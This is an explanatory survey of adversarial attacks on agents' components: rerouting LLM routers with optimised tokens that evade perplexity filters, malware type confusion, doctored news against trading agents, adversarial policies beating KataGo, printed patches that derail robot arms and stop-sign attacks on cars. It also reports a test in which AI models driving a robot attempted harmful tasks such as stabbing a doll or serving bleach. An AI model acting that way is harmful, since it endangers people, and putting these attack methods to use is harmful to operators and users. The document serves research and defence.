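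An attacker could realistically publish 100 tools in an open catalogue, such as the official registry for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Jawad and Brunel note that open catalogues require little more than a free account or a cheap web domain, set no limit on the number of entries, and usually remove abusive ones only after an agent has used them. Company catalogues that vet each tool are harder to flood, and Jawad and Brunel exclude them from their threat model. An open catalogue could limit how many tools each publisher may add, but an attacker could get round that by opening more accounts.

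## How are the classifiers that route and sort an agent's inputs misled?

Many applications save money by sending easy requests to a cheap language model and hard ones to an expensive model. A learned router picks the model, and a few meaningless tokens at the start of a request can make it pick the expensive one nearly every time. The answer is usually at least as good as before, so the user notices nothing, but the application's operator pays more.

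### A score and a threshold

In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) attacked four open-source routers that share a simple design. A scoring function S estimates how difficult a query x is, and the router sends the query to the cheap model if S(x) is below a threshold τ and to the expensive model otherwise.

The operator sets the threshold τ by scoring a sample of typical queries and finding the value that sends the desired share, about half in these tests, to the expensive model. The threshold depends heavily on the sample. A threshold set on ordinary chat messages sent about 98% of exam and maths questions to the expensive model, so the researchers set a separate one for each kind of question.

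The routers differ in how they compute S. One looks up similar past queries and checks which model's answers people preferred. Another uses matrix factorisation, which learns a vector for each model and combines it with the query's vector to predict how well that model will do. The other two are a BERT classifier and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to rate difficulty from 1 to 5.

Shafran and colleagues borrow the term "control plane" from computer networking for the software that decides which models process which inputs. A system has control-plane integrity if adversarial queries cannot subvert those decisions. Suppose the operator's policy is that at most half of all queries may go to the expensive model. An attacker who pushes the share above half has broken the system's control-plane integrity, even if every answer is correct. (Control-flow integrity, the property of CaMeL-NOVA,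 concerns which steps of a plan an agent runs.)

### Instructions and optimised tokens

The obvious attack is to tell the router that the query is complex and needs a high-quality answer. Shafran and colleagues tried four wordings of this instruction, two they wrote themselves and two written by language models. They also tried ten random tokens, and ten tokens optimised by hill climbing to raise the router's score. They ran the optimisation without a query, so that the same sequence could be put in front of every query. The table shows the results on grade-school maths problems. "Moved up" is the share of cheap-model queries that switched to the expensive model, and "moved down" is the share of expensive-model queries that switched to the cheap one.

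| Router | Instruction: moved up | Instruction: moved down | Random tokens: moved up | Optimised tokens: moved up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past queries | 4–6% | 46–77% | 58% | 98% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0% | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| BERT classifier | 0–98% | 0–95% | 37% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 2–9% | 9–43% | 41% | 94% |

The instructions mostly failed because these routers only predict how hard a query is or which model will answer it better, so they score a sentence about complexity like any other text. With matrix factorisation, all four wordings sent every query to the cheap model, the opposite of the intended result. In one of the exceptions, a single wording moved nearly every query past the BERT classifier on all three test sets, presumably because its words resembled those of a hard query.

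The optimised tokens change the score directly. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the Llama router's internal representations in *RerouteGuard* and found that simple queries prefixed with these tokens lay closer to complex queries than to other simple ones.

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that users may write routing instructions into their messages. The danger is more serious when the router is a general-purpose language model working from a prompt, because such a model has learned to follow instructions.

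### Transfer to commercial routers

Across all four routers and three test sets, the white-box attack moved 94% of cheap-model queries to the expensive model and none from the expensive model to the cheap one. When Shafran and colleagues optimised the tokens on one router and used them on another, the average fell to 70%, with 57% on multiple-choice exam questions. Lengthening the sequences from 10 tokens to 50 raised the overall transfer rate to 84%. An attacker may also be able to train a router that mimics the target more closely. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes an attack that optimises its tokens on such a router.

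Shafran and colleagues then tried their 40 sequences on commercial routers in late 2024, using 72 open-ended questions. On Unify, 79% to 91% of the queries that had gone to the cheaper model went to the more expensive one instead, depending on which open-source router was used to generate the sequences, and the total cost rose by a factor of about 1.7. On OpenRouter, nine of the 40 sequences moved every query from Llama-3-70b to GPT-4o, raising the cost from $0.03 to $0.25, while others had no effect.

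The attack worked less well on NotDiamond, moving 15% to 21% of cheap-model queries to the expensive model. NotDiamond already sent 82% of ordinary queries to the expensive model, so only about 13 questions were left to move. But the rate was just as low, 13% to 16%, with a different expensive model and a more even split. These services have probably changed since, so the results show that the attack can transfer to a commercial product, but not how any current router would perform.

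### Who is harmed

On the maths problems, the attack raised the share of correct answers from 44–50% to 63–67%, because more questions reached the better model. Scores hardly changed on the other two test sets, where the two models were about equally good. The jumbled characters that misled the much simpler routers had little effect on the language models. A few replies contained a comment about the characters, followed by an answer to the question.

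An operator who monitors only the quality of answers would therefore see no problem, but would pay more for the models. An agent that calls a model at every step of a task could incur the extra cost many times. A competitor might reroute queries to hurt the business, and a customer might do it to get better service than he has paid for. If the operator charges X per query and the expensive model costs Y per query, with Y greater than X, the operator loses Y − X on every rerouted query.

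The lamp seller would gain nothing by raising a shopping service's costs, but he might gain by getting queries sent to the cheaper model, if the router reads his listing and that model is easier to fool with an altered photo. Shafran and colleagues optimised tokens to lower the router's score. On three of the routers, this moved 48% to 80% of the maths queries that would have gone to the expensive model to the cheaper one, but on the Llama router it moved only 4%. They leave to future work the question of using rerouting as a first step toward fooling the whole system.

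### Filtering out unnatural text

The optimised tokens look like gibberish, so filtering out text with high perplexity seems an easy defence. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and gibberish scores high. With a suitable threshold, a perplexity filter caught 97% of the altered maths queries aimed at one router and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones.

Shafran and colleagues got round it by adding perplexity to the attacker's objective. The search now maximised

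S(c + x) − α · |PPL(c) − ρ|,

where c is the added sequence, c + x is that sequence followed by the query, PPL is perplexity, ρ is the perplexity of a typical query and α sets the weight of the penalty. With a sequence produced this way, the same filter caught nothing. The attack still moved 70% to 98% of cheap-model maths queries up. Aiming for a typical perplexity works better than making it as low as possible, because unusually predictable text also stands out.

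Zhang and colleagues tested triggers in fluent English, which a language model wrote after reading many difficult questions. A perplexity filter caught none of the triggers, and they redirected 41% to 90% of the cheap model's maths queries to a more expensive model. The paper describes this attacker as having no knowledge of the router, but the researchers used the four target routers to select the difficult questions, so an attacker without access to those routers might succeed less often.

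The paper's own defence, RerouteGuard, is a classifier trained on examples of such triggers. It compares each new query with four ordinary ones and takes a majority vote. It stopped all the known attacks in the main test and wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless but difficult queries. When the attacker had full access to the router and RerouteGuard and optimised against both, 26% to 32% of attacks succeeded. The learned filters that screen an agent's inputs for attacks are also classifiers and share this weakness.

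*Smart Model Routing* recommends basing the routing decision on information the application controls, such as the task type and the customer's account, instead of the user's text. An attacker can't change that information with a string of tokens. But requests of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty, and learned routers exist to detect that difference, so an operator who routes this way would give up some of the savings.

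### Malware that still has to run

Gmail uses a learned classifier called Magika to identify each file's type, then sends the file to a malware scanner that specialises in that type. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker can alter a malicious file so that Magika mistakes its type. A PDF might then go to the scanner for Windows programs, which misses the malware, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner. An agent that opens attachments marked as safe would open this one.

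A perturbation budget like the one for pixels makes little sense for malware, because changing one byte can stop a program from running, while adding a large block of unused data may not affect what it does. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) therefore requires the altered file to keep its malicious function and evade the classifier, however many bytes have changed.

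That condition is harder to check than a limit on pixel values, since no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. Researchers usually run both and compare what they do. *Tarallo* (2025) ran original and altered malware five times each in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and found that the altered version kept its function in 89% of cases. Some of the remaining differences may not mean that the function was lost, because a program can behave differently from one run to the next.

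Many detectors classify a file using features computed from it, such as a graph of which functions call one another. An attacker can calculate features that fool such a detector without having a working program that produces them, so a high success rate on features alone is weak evidence that a malicious file would get through. *PhantomCall* (2026) compares its attack with an earlier one that can't be tested on a detector that reads raw bytes, because it outputs only altered graphs.

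Classifiers can also mistake harmless files for malicious ones. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) considers files altered to cause this error, which could make an agent reject an invoice it was supposed to pay.

### Headlines that still have to read the same

A wrong label can lose money in automated trading. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) built a system that trades ten large US stocks. One language model matches each headline to a company, and another scores its sentiment from −1 to 1. The system uses a seven-day average of these scores and a price forecast to decide whether to buy, sell or hold. In a 14-month simulation without attacks, it returned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% for the price forecast alone.

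The attacker could alter only headlines about one company on one day. One version of the attack replaced some letters of the company's name with lookalike characters from another alphabet. With FinBERT, a language model for financial text, the system then failed to match 99.1% of the altered headlines to the right company. At least one trading decision changed on every attacked day, and the final return fell by 3.67 percentage points on average. The other version used text invisible on the page, which reversed the sentiment of 66% of headlines and lowered the return by 3.18 points on average.

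One day can matter this much because changing one trade changes how much money is available for every later trade. That also makes the damage hard to control, since an attacker couldn't know the outcome in advance. In the worst case, altering headlines about Tesla lowered the return by 17.7 percentage points, but altering headlines about Nvidia on the following day raised it by 4.6. The system's owners might not notice an attack, since the system still made a profit of about 15.5% after an average one.

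Rizvani and colleagues repeated the look-alike attack with nine other models. Correct matches fell from 97% to 88% with OpenAI's o3 and from 95% to 50% with GPT-5. The paper also reports how often the attacks affected trading, but for all nine models this figure is the same as the drop in matching accuracy, to a tenth of a percentage point. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to agree so closely, so the simulation with FinBERT is better evidence about trades.

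These headlines look unchanged to a human reader, so they meet the strictest budget one could set for visible changes. A budget is much harder to define when the edits are visible. Deleting "not" from a sentence changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps an edited news item only if one model rates it as similar enough to the original and another doesn't flag it as misinformation. The permitted edits still include changing key figures and reversing what a statement implies for the market, so an agent that sells after reading a false figure may have understood the text correctly.

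Their attack changed 26.7% of an agent's Bitcoin trading decisions, but this is weak evidence of what small edits alone can do. Injected items made up 69% of the news the agent retrieved. The attack also altered the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence, which someone who can only publish news couldn't do.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, fabricated news reports without requiring them to be similar to an original text. These reports changed 62% of trading decisions, while prompt injections changed only 14%. Two 30-word templates worked on all 15 stocks, but some successful reports stopped working entirely when the researchers removed a named source or a "BREAKING" tag and left the claim unchanged. This isn't clearly a mistake, because it is reasonable to give more weight to a named source, though giving more weight to the word "BREAKING" is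 harder to defend.

The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a cleaner test, in which a rival attacked pricing agents by changing only how market data was presented. The agents' prices shifted even though the numbers stayed the same.

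## How are planners and control policies misled?

A policy chooses a sequence of actions, and each action changes what it observes next. An attacker can therefore wait to attack until a mistake would do the most damage. A single mistake can also lead to others, but the agent has chances to recover, which a classifier does not.

The effect of an error depends heavily on whether the policy recovers from it. Suppose a robot needs 100 steps for a task and has a 1% chance of an error at each one. On average, it spends one step off course if it corrects every error one step later, and about 37 if it never recovers. Many current robot policies learn by copying demonstrations. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total loss from such a policy's errors can grow with the square of the number of steps, because an error takes the policy into situations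 that no demonstration covered, where it makes more errors.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes a similar build-up across a robot's components, in which a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, an unsafe plan and finally a dangerous action. This doesn't always happen, because a robot that misjudges a cup's position in one camera frame, or a car that misreads a sign, gets another frame a moment later and may correct the error.

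The choice of moment can save an attacker most of the work. In Pong, a video game of table tennis, it hardly matters where the paddle moves while the ball is on the far side of the screen. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore perturbed a frame only when

maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s) > β,

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s, and β is a threshold. A large gap means that the policy strongly prefers one action to another, which usually happens when the choice matters. In five Atari games, this reduced the score as much as perturbing every frame, with about a quarter as many perturbations. A second attack planned a whole series of perturbations to lead the agent into a situation the attacker had chosen, and succeeded more than 70% of the time.

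### False observations, true states

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) began this line of work with *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They applied the fast gradient sign method to policies that played four Atari games. A game frame has no correct label, so they used the policy's own preferred action as the label and perturbed the frame to make that action less likely. Scores fell sharply for policies trained with each of three algorithms. Perturbations computed on one policy often worked on another, even one trained with a different algorithm.

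That attack treats each frame separately and does not account for the consequences of the wrong action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) included them in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a sequence of choices. At each step the world is in a state s and the agent takes an action a. The state and action together determine the reward R and the probability p of each possible next state s′.

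In their version, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, an adversary ν replaces what the policy observes with a false state ν(s). He must pick it from a permitted set B(s), such as all images within a budget ε of the true one. The policy acts on the false state, but the true state determines what happens next:

a ~ π(· | ν(s)), s′ ~ p(· | s, a).

The altered lamp photo fits this model. It makes the shopping agent observe a brass lamp, but the lamp the agent buys is still plastic.

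The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. Under the worst possible adversary it is

V(s) = min Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the minimum runs over all false states ŝ in B(s), and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Because V also appears on the right, the adversary weighs the future as well as the present reward. He may prefer a perturbation that costs the agent nothing now but steers it into a corner ten steps later.

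If the agent's policy is fixed, finding this adversary means solving an ordinary Markov decision process in which the actions are the perturbations and the reward is whatever the agent loses. An attacker can therefore train the adversary with the same reinforcement learning methods that produced the agent.

Defending the policy is harder. In an ordinary Markov decision process some policy is best from every state, and it never needs to randomise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that neither fact survives the adversary. They also proved that the adversary can lower the value of any state by at most

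α · max D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)),

where D measures how much the action probabilities change, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap, and the maximum runs over all states and permitted false states. They used this to train sturdier policies, with a penalty for letting the action probabilities change within the budget. As a guarantee the bound is weak. The constant α grows roughly with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for a typical γ of 0.99, so the bound promises little unless the probabilities barely move at all.

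### Opponents whose behaviour is the attack

Some attackers can't alter a policy's observations but can act in its environment. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) studied two-player games between simulated robots, including one in which a humanoid tries to run past an opponent to a finish line. They kept the runner's policy fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a new opponent against it. The opponent had no access to the runner's parameters and trained on less than 3% as much experience as the runner had.

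The new opponent never learned to block. It fell over and lay twitching on the ground, and the runner usually fell over too. This opponent won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal opponent that stood and tried to block. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner did much better against the twitching opponent and worse against normal ones.

The attack works because the runner was trained only against opponents that were trying to play well, and the attacker moves in ways that produce observations far outside that experience. The attacker doesn't perturb these observations, which accurately show it lying on the ground. The state-adversarial model doesn't cover the attack, because the attacker changes the true state.

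The simulated runners were not very capable, so stronger policies might not have the same weaknesses. Go was a good game for testing this.

### Beating KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. Before each move, a tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations, so KataGo is a planner as well as a policy. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

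One adversary trained by playing repeatedly against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. Like ordinary Go programs, it searches ahead, but they model the opponent's replies as the moves they would make themselves, while the adversary queried KataGo's own network for KataGo's replies. It therefore learned which moves work against KataGo in particular, whether or not they are good moves in general. This required querying the network but not computing gradients through it. Training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

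The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules often used for computer Go. Go players objected that this exploited a technicality, since humans would have scored the position as a win for KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary.

The second adversary wins on the board. In Go, connected stones form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attack goes roughly as follows:

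1. The adversary builds a small group in an area that KataGo controls.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and in doing so joins its own stones into a large ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside, mixing in moves elsewhere on the board.
4. KataGo could still rescue the ring for many moves, but its network rates the ring as safe and the game as almost certainly won. By the time the estimate drops, it is too late, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

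The adversary beat KataGo in more than 97% of games at settings where KataGo is superhuman, even though the adversary loses to human amateurs. More search helps KataGo only up to a point, and the adversary still won most games when KataGo explored ten million positions per move. The search uses the same network to evaluate the position at the end of each continuation, so it misses the danger to the ring of stones unless it goes deep enough to reach the capture.

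People can learn the adversary's strategy. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, studied its games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. KataGo misevaluates a certain kind of position, and any opponent who knows this can set one up.

### Defended versions of KataGo

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from these attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two of their own. The first alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the current adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The transformer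 should have avoided the trouble with rings if the convolutional design was the cause.

The two retrained versions resisted the attacks they had trained on. The researchers then trained a new adversary against each system. These adversaries won 91% of games against the developers' version, 81% against the version from nine rounds of training and 78% against the transformer. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on capturing a ring. In training, KataGo had learned to handle particular rings but not the general fact about rings that human players grasp after a few examples.

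The attacker in these tests had the advantage of unlimited games against an opponent that had stopped learning. A developer who keeps updating a system gives an attacker less time. In other respects, Go favours the defender. Unlike a web agent or a household robot, the Go program works under exact rules, is far better than any human, and learned by playing against an opponent that was always trying to beat it.

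### Printed patches and robot arms

A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. These are typically small changes in the position and angle of the robot's hand, plus a command to open or close the gripper. The usual attack places a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, where the camera can see it. The patch can have any colours, so the attack is limited by the patch's size instead of the budget ε.

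The attacker here is weaker than the state-adversarial one because he must choose a single pattern in advance and can't change it in response to what the robot does. Three studies from 2026 tested whether a fixed pattern can spoil a task that takes hundreds of steps. All three used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. One of its four task groups consists of longer tasks.

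Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, assumed that the attacker sees only the first 10 to 40 frames of a task. He puts the patch where the model's attention is strongest, and then chooses its colours to minimise

−Σ d² − 12 Σ cos(m, u).

The distance d is how far the patch shifts the model's attention for each object named in the instruction. The vector m is the direction in which the model would move the hand, and u is the direction that would put the sharpest bend in the hand's path so far. The attack needs access to the model's internals, such as its attention maps.

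*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to produce a patch that looks like an ordinary picture. The attack adds noise to a normal image, then uses an image generator to remove the noise gradually. After each step, it nudges the image toward a pattern that makes the robot carry out a chosen action, such as standing still. With full access to the model, the attacker uses a gradient to find the direction of the nudge. Without that access, the attacker tries 2,048 random variations per step and observes the robot's predicted actions, for a total of 204,800 queries per patch.

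In *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has full access to one policy, FastWAM, and none to the other four targets. The patch is designed to change FastWAM's internal representation of its planned movements as much as possible. The researchers optimised it only on the longer tasks and placed it under an object that the robot had to pick up.

The table shows how often the robots completed their tasks. In the third study, the researchers made two patches that performed about equally well, and the table includes results for only one of them.

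| Policy | Attacker's access | Tested on | No patch | Harmless patch | Adversarial patch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, bottle into pot | Partial | Real arm | 72% | Not tested | 12% | Wang and colleagues |
| OpenVLA, toy between bowls | Partial | Real arm | 58% | Not tested | 8% | Wang and colleagues |
| OpenVLA | Full | Simulator | 76.5% | 60.5% | 0% | Han and colleagues |
| OpenVLA | Predicted actions | Simulator | 76.5% | 60.5% | 14% | Han and colleagues |
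| FastWAM | Full | Simulator | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% | Liu and colleagues |
| LaWAM | None | Simulator | 99% | 92.3% | 36.8% | Liu and colleagues |
| Cosmos Policy | None | Simulator | 98.5% | 86% | 38.8% | Liu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | Simulator | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50% | Liu and colleagues |
| π0 | None | Simulator | 93% | 76.3% | 26% | Liu and colleagues |

### What a harmless patch reveals

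Any unfamiliar object in view can confuse a robot. To measure this effect, Han and colleagues repeated their test with an ordinary picture in place of the adversarial one, and Liu and colleagues used a square of random colours. OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of runs with no patch, 39.5% with the ordinary picture and 100% with the white-box patch. The presence of a picture therefore raised the failure rate by 16 percentage points, and the optimised pattern added another 60.5.

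The share of the damage due to the attack itself varies a great deal. Random colours account for only 7 of the 62 points of lost success on LaWAM, but 33 of 63 on FastWAM. On the longer tasks in the study by Han and colleagues, OpenVLA failed in 67% of runs with the harmless picture and in 80% with the patch made from predicted actions alone, so reporting only the 80% would greatly overstate the attack's effect.

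The hardware results from Wang and colleagues lack this control. With 50 trials per condition, the falls from 72% to 12% and from 58% to 8% are much too large to be due to chance. But the print was 18 centimetres square and faced the camera, and an ordinary photograph of that size might have caused some of the failures.

The same gap affects their simulator results, which count every failed run as a success for the attack, including runs that would have failed anyway. When the attacker had seen only ten frames, OpenVLA failed in 33% of runs on LIBERO's spatial tasks. Han and colleagues measured a 27% failure rate on those tasks with a harmless picture, so the pattern may have caused very few of the failures. With 30 frames, the failure rate was 74%, which a harmless picture can't plausibly explain.

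The spatial tasks were among the hardest to disrupt. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the tasks' short, tightly constrained movements, which often let the robot correct a small deviation before the end. Compressing or blurring the image helped much less, lowering the average failure rate across the four groups of tasks from 81% to 79% at best.

### Control over what goes wrong

Because a task can fail without the attacker controlling the robot, Han and colleagues also measured the share of steps in which OpenVLA took the action the attacker had chosen. It rose from 25% without a patch to 82% with full access and 67% with access to predicted actions. They also tested a printed patch on a real arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, carried on when the researchers removed it and stopped again when they put it back. A coincidence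 is therefore unlikely, but the researchers don't report the number of trials, and an ordinary print might also have made the arm hesitate.

Liu and colleagues gave the attacker a different kind of control, the choice of which object the robot fails to handle. In six tasks with two objects to move, they moved the finished patch from under the first object to under the second. Only 7 of 300 runs across the five policies succeeded. In 265 of the 293 failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly, so the attacker had in effect chosen when the task would go wrong, using a pattern that never changes.

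The main result also depends on the patch's position. When the same patch was at fixed spots on the table instead of under an object, the robot's success rates stayed between 51% and 91%. The attacker therefore has to know which object the robot will reach for and place a 25-centimetre square under it.

The patch also transferred to policies that were not used to create it, far better than PRAC's product photos transferred to proprietary web agents. All five policies presumably learned from the same simulated scenes, which would make transfer easier. Liu and colleagues report that printed copies also disrupted a real robot.

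A smaller object can also do damage. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, put a patterned ball with a radius of 3 centimetres on the table. They had no gradients, so they estimated how to change the pattern P from pairs of simulated runs. They added a random pattern Δ of tiny changes in one run, subtracted it in the other and compared the resulting losses:

[L(P + cΔ) − L(P − cΔ)] / 2c.

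If the result is positive, the next version of P moves away from Δ; otherwise, it moves toward Δ. Each step needs only two runs, however many pixels the pattern has, but the whole optimisation took about a week.

On a real two-armed robot, average success over five tasks fell from 43% to 18% with one policy, RDT, and from 60% to 28% with another, π0. Yang and colleagues didn't test a plain ball for comparison, but their simulator results offer an indirect check. Half of the simulator tests included random lighting and clutter, which alone lowered π0's success from roughly 75% to 35%. Adding the patterned ball lowered it to 2%. One more ordinary object would probably matter little on a cluttered table, so the pattern seems to cause much of the harm.

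### Blurred cameras and dangerous requests

General-purpose models can also control robots, and they are supposed to refuse dangerous instructions. In November 2026, the company Robocurve tested whether they still refuse when they can't see properly. Antipov (2026) describes the tests in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, a Russian news report. Five models, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, took turns controlling a real two-armed robot. Each received images from three cameras, chose a movement, then received new images.

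All five tasks were dangerous. In one, the model had to stab an object that was a baby doll, and in another it had to make someone a drink from a bottle labelled as bleach. The containers were empty and the electrical equipment was not live. Robocurve ran 300 trials with normal images, 300 with blurred images and 300 with images it had edited to make the objects look harmless, for instance by replacing the doll with an apple.

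The models attempted the dangerous task in 27% of trials with normal images, 88% with blurred images and 97% with edited ones. With blurred images, Gemini 4 Argon attempted it in 45% of trials, and the other four models in 97% to 100%. A separate model judged whether the robot had attempted the task, and nobody checked where the objects ended up, so the figures measure decisions rather than injuries.

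The edited images are the less informative test of judgement because a model that sees an apple has no reason to refuse to cut it. The 97% mainly confirms that a robot can't avoid a danger that is missing from its camera images. An attacker would also need control of the video feed, which is much harder to get than a place to leave a printed patch.

The blurred images are more troubling because they required no optimisation or false information. The models could have detected that they couldn't identify the object, and most went ahead anyway. A dirty lens could have the same effect without an attacker. According to Antipov, the researchers want robots to stop when they lack information, even if the user tells them to continue. But Robocurve used only dangerous tasks, so its tests don't show how much ordinary work a robot with that rule would leave undone.

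## When does a fooled component change what the whole agent does?

A self-driving car can fail to detect a stop sign in half of its camera frames and still stop at the line. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes model-level attacks, which make one model give a wrong output, from system-level attacks, which change the vehicle's surroundings so that the vehicle itself violates a requirement, for instance by hitting a pedestrian. Researchers rarely test for system-level effects. The taxonomy's initial search returned 9,748 papers, and only 21 made it into the final set.

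### Stop signs that the car still obeyed

Several research groups have designed patterns that hide a stop sign from an object detector, the model that finds and labels things in each camera frame. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether these patterns make a car run the sign. They printed five altered signs at full size, filmed them from the road from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often the target detectors missed them. They then ran complete driving software in a simulator and randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output at the measured rates.

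Averaged over all distances, the detectors missed four of the five altered signs in 41% to 71% of frames and the fifth in 5%. But the car never ran a sign in ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 miles per hour.

The main reason is the tracker, a program between the detector and the brakes that links detections from successive frames into one object. With one common setting, it registers an object after four consecutive detections and drops it only after six consecutive misses. If the detector misses the sign in each frame with independent probability m, the chance that it misses the sign in six given frames is m⁶.

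The attack also has to make the tracker drop the sign while the car still has room to stop, which takes about 15 metres at 30 miles per hour. One of the altered signs was still visible to its detector in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so m was 0.096 and m⁶ was less than one in a million. If m were 0.98, m⁶ would be 0.89.

Averaging over distance can also make an attack look much more effective than it is. The 71% figure is for a sign designed to fool YOLOv2, an older detector that never found an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres either. Over the same distances, YOLOv2 missed the ordinary sign 66% of the time on average, so the pattern accounts for only 5 of the 71 percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

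### Attacks designed around the car

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for how a car approaches a sign. They optimised the pattern only for distances at which the detector can normally find the sign and the car still has room to stop.

They also changed the mix of sign sizes used in the optimisation. Earlier attacks weighted every size equally, but a car approaching at a steady speed records far more frames in which the sign is distant and looks small. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = Lf/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, so the number of frames recorded with the sign near a given size s is proportional to 1/s². The car records 7.5 times as many frames with the sign between 30 and 40 pixels wide as with the sign between 90 and 100.

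Together, the two changes raised the share of trials in which the car ran the sign from 0% to about 70%, averaged over six combinations of attack, detector and speed. The size change alone raised it to about 20%, and the distance change alone to about 28%. Within the distances that matter, the detectors missed the redesigned signs in 57% to 85% of frames, compared with 27% to 34% for the originals.

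The older attacks' zero violation rate depends partly on the car's settings. In a further test at 35 miles per hour, the researchers varied the tracker and how hard the car could brake. One of the older attacks caused violations in 18% of runs on average, and in 50% with gentle braking and a tracker that drops an object after five misses. The redesigned version caused them in 98%.

An older attack for hiding pedestrians, a patterned T-shirt designed only to fool a detector, also worked without any redesign. It led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, and a redesigned shirt led to collisions in 82%. Against YOLOv2, the original shirt had hidden its wearer in at least 86% of frames between 15 and 35 metres. A tracker can compensate for occasional missed detections, but not when the detector misses the pedestrian for most of the approach.

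### When memory helps the attacker

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that many commercial cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, longer than the simulated tracker would. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, but one success may be enough to make the car register a false sign.

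An attack that fools the detector less often can still be more likely to change what the car does. Suppose the car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign and responds to a single detection. An attack that hides a real sign 90% of the time must succeed all 20 times, which has probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. An attack that creates a false detection only 10% of the time needs to succeed just once, which has probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

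*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that its attack made production vehicles display a false 5 km/h limit or children-crossing sign in 97% of runs. The researchers cleared each car's memory between runs so that a sign remembered from one run couldn't count as a success in the next. They measured what appeared on the display, so the result doesn't show that a car would brake.

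An attacker can also exploit the way a vehicle's movement changes what it sees next. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes a patterned umbrella that draws a camera drone dangerously close to the person it is following. The umbrella looks larger as the drone approaches, so the researchers designed the pattern to keep working as the distance shrinks. They tested it on real drones, including commercial models from DJI and HoverAir.

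Closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle's actions affect its later observations, can be hard to interpret. In *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of driving models that write out their reasoning, attacks sometimes reduced one kind of incident because another kind happened first. Some models also drove off the road so often without an attack that the attacks' effect on off-road driving was unclear.

### Steering without a tracker

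*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tests a simpler design on small robot cars. A network predicts from each camera frame where the road goes, and that prediction sets the steering directly, with no tracker to filter out errors. The researchers ran each attack ten times, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack.

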